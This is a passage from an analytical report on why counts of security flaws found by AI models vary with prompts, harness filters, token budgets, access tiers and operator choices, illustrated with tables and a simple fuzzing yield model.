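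| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The engineered prompt raised the number of flaws GPT-5.5 found by 8% and the number GLM-5.1 found by 134%. GPT-5.5 found 2.6 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt, but only 1.2 times as many with the engineered one. In field reports, the operators don't share a prompt. If GPT-5.5's operator used the engineered prompt and GLM-5.1's used the minimal one, GPT-5.5 would find 2.8 times as many flaws. If the prompts were swapped, GLM-5.1 would find almost 90% as many as GPT-5.5.

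With the engineered prompt in place, adding the code map helped only Gemma, and it reduced GLM-5.1's count from 71.5 to 42. These are rough estimates, since a model's count with the minimal prompt could shift by a third between runs. Variation that large makes Composer-2.5's small lead over GPT-5.5 with the engineered prompt unreliable, but it probably doesn't explain GLM-5.1's gain.

Prompts can also change the budget. GLM-5.1's average cost per run rose from $13 to $71 with the engineered prompt, so some of its gain may come from doing more work. The share of its reports that failed review also rose, from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5's cost hardly changed, and the prompt had little effect on its count.

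*MetaVul* (2026) also finds sizeable harness effects on a narrower task, distinguishing a vulnerable function from its repaired version. An automated process repeatedly revised the harness, and the largest resulting gains in accuracy were 23.3 percentage points for Opus 4.6 and 25.8 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Harnesses tuned on one model also helped other models, just as Mozilla's tuning with Opus 4.6 may have helped Mythos Preview.

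Filters matter as much as prompts when a report gives a raw total of findings. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small models. The run with Gemma produced 30 findings. After checking them by hand, clearbluejar judged one to be a real defect, and it was not the showcased flaw. clearbluejar then added a stage that used the same model to check whether an attacker could reach each problem. This cut the 30 findings to 5, and the other model's from 21 to 4. The stage also kept the showcased flaw in all five tests where clearbluejar supplied it. A trial on fresh code would be stronger evidence, because clearbluejar added the stage after seeing the false alarms it was meant to remove.

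The same experiment shows how easily one run can mislead. Both models seemed to miss the showcased flaw at first. But when clearbluejar repeated the scan of the vulnerable file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. The other model's review stage had initially dropped the flaw, but kept it in 11 of 14 repeats.

A filter can remove real flaws as well as false alarms. In DeepSec, each model reviews its own findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde checked what 24 models rejected in this review and found that, after removing duplicates, the models had discarded 455 real problems and kept 3,979. The models lost about one in ten real problems, counting ordinary bugs, and some models were much stricter than others.

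A harness can drop code before the model receives it. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) constructed a file that six harnesses all dropped, five of them without any notice. One file can't show how often this happens in practice, but a report of zero findings is weak evidence about a model unless the operator can confirm that the model received the code. An operator could test this with little effort by planting a known flaw in the target and checking that the system reports it.

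### What a larger budget buys

Research on fuzzing offers a simple explanation for the diminishing returns from extra searching. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines found the same flaws in half the time. But finding each additional flaw in a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed rose exponentially with the number of additional flaws.

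They explain the pattern by treating each test input as a random draw. If input after input has probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i, then n inputs find on average

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose a program has ten flaws that one input in 1,000 triggers, ten that one in 10,000 triggers, ten that one in 100,000 triggers, and so on. A thousand inputs will trigger about 7 of the flaws, ten thousand about 17, and a hundred thousand about 27. Each tenfold increase adds about ten more, because it triggers the rest of one group and most of the next.

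A language model's success rate often rises with its token budget along a curve similar to that of repeated random draws, even though the model reads code and forms hypotheses. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget raised success rates by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested on short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

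A larger budget does not help with every task. In the same study, raising the token limit on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from about 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated how completed runs would have scored at lower budgets. Success rose with budget on hacking challenges, but not on a test of investigating security incidents. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) finds that returns to one long session eventually fall below the logarithmic pattern, at which point starting fresh sessions is a better use of tokens.

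The hacking challenges also give the model a signal when it succeeds, so it can keep trying until then. In a bug search, a test case that crashes the program gives a similar signal. But many logic errors, such as a mistaken rule about who may read a file, produce no such signal, so extra budget may help less in finding them.

To see what a tenfold budget gap does to a comparison of counts, suppose yield follows the logarithmic pattern:

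Y = a + b × log₁₀(B)

Here B is the budget, and b is the number of flaws that a tenfold increase adds. If two equally good models search identical code and one has ten times the budget, the ratio of their counts is

1 + b/Y

where Y is the smaller count. In the fuzzing example b is 10, so the gap produces a ratio of 2.4 early in the search (17 to 7) and 1.6 later (27 to 17).

In Galea Curmi and Wilde's repeat runs on real code, an average run found 68% to 91% of the security flaws that two runs found together, depending on the model. A second run therefore raised the count by 10% to 47%. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of flaws, a tenfold budget, which is about 3.3 doublings, would multiply the count by about 1.3 to 2.6. This extrapolates a long way from two runs, but it suggests that a tenfold budget gap could account for a twofold difference in counts between equally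 good models, though probably not a tenfold one.

Dividing each count of flaws by its budget would not correct for a difference in budget. In the fuzzing example, the smaller search finds 17 flaws and the larger one finds 27 for ten times the money. The larger search therefore looks about six times worse per unit of budget, even though both use the same method. An analyst needs either equal budgets or a record of when each search found each flaw, so that the counts can be compared at the same spending.

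Models also differ in how much they gain from extra budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of security task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from roughly 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading ones. A comparison at a low budget can therefore hide much of a newer model's advantage, and no single correction for budget will suit both models.

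### Access tiers and refusals

A model may also fail to find a flaw because it declines to look, or because a separate safeguard blocks the request. OpenAI sells several levels of access to security teams through its Daybreak programme. The Blue tier removes the filters that OpenAI places around its general models. The Red tier gives approved users models with extra security training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each setup completed requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining flaws into an attack:

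| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Only the first two rows hold the model fixed. They barely differ because, even without the outer filters, the model itself still refused nearly all of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol trained further, both to refuse less and to be better at security work, so the jump from 2% to 95% reflects changes in both access and model.

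OpenAI's other tests suggest that most of this jump comes from willingness. With Blue access, Sol scored higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, although OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, a test of building working exploits, when each model had 300 turns. Doubling the limit to 600 turns narrowed its lead, so budget affected that comparison. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on two other tests, but none of these results shows a difference in ability close to 2% versus 95%.

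The measured success rate is roughly the share of tasks a model attempts multiplied by its success rate on those tasks. A model that attempts 2% of tasks and succeeds on 60% of those will score 1.2%, while one that attempts 95% and succeeds on 40% of those will score 38% and appear about thirty times as capable.

OpenAI chose requests that its general model tends to refuse, so safeguards should affect ordinary code review much less. They are still a serious confounder when one operator has special access and another uses the public product. A fair report would give both operators' access tiers and count refusals separately from failed searches. Semgrep partly did this by giving empty or refused responses their own category, though that category can still mix refusals with technical failures.

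### Expert steering and the choice of target

There is little direct evidence about how operators affect results. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives experts and beginners the same model, harness, budget and code, then compares the flaws they find.

The closest evidence concerns people working without language models. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* tested an assembly-line process for bug hunters and found evidence that teams are more effective when they cover many targets before going deep on any. The same could be true of people directing AI agents, but agents are much cheaper than people to run in parallel, so the best strategy may differ.

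Telling a system which file to search can also save a lot of work. Vidoc's searches cost up to $30 per file, so running its workflow on all 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel could cost up to about $1 million. The hint saves far less with AISLE's simple scanner, whose scans of two kernels and all related tests cost under $100 in total, excluding the time staff spent checking the results.

Prompt writing is part of the operator's job too. The engineered prompt in Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment contained security knowledge that a beginner might not think to include, so its effect of 8% to 134% suggests roughly how much an expert could add. Galea Curmi and Wilde also cite a report from the security company XBOW that Opus 4.7's advantages appeared only when it was prompted differently from its predecessor. An operator who switches models and keeps the old prompts may therefore underrate the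 new one.

### Which factors move results most

The engineered DeepSec setup shows typical gaps between models: Opus 4.6 averaged 65 confirmed security flaws per run, Opus 5 averaged 76.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 95. The largest gap is a factor of 1.5, and part of it may come from the agent software, since Claude and GPT models ran in their own vendors' tools. Several factors in the table can make a larger difference even when the model stays the same. The rows run from the largest measured effect to the smallest, but the order is approximate because the measures differ. The operator is last because its effect is unknown.

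| Factor | Measured effect | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and access | 1.5% to 2.0% of requests completed when only the filters change; up to 95.0% with a retrained model | Weak for bug finding: one vendor's private test of requests likely to cause refusals, and the large change does not hold the model fixed |
| Amount of code in view | Opus 4.6 went from 0 of 8 to 8 of 8 on two flaws | Moderate: a direct comparison with repeats, but only two known flaws and sensitive to grading |
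| Filtering of reports | Reports cut from 30 to 5 and from 21 to 4; self-review lost about a tenth of real findings | Weak for the cut, from one small experiment; moderate for the loss, from 24 models on one program |
| Prompt | 1.1 to 2.3 times as many confirmed flaws | Fairly good: four models on flaws not yet public, but one program, two runs each and some change in spending |
| Tenfold budget | About 1.3 to 2.6 times as many flaws | Moderate for the logarithmic pattern; weak for the size, which extrapolates from pairs of runs |
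| Code map added to a good prompt | 0.6 to 1.2 times as many confirmed flaws | Fairly good, with the same limits as for the prompt |
| Operator's skill and choice of target | Unknown | Very thin: no direct experiment with AI systems, and one study of human teams |
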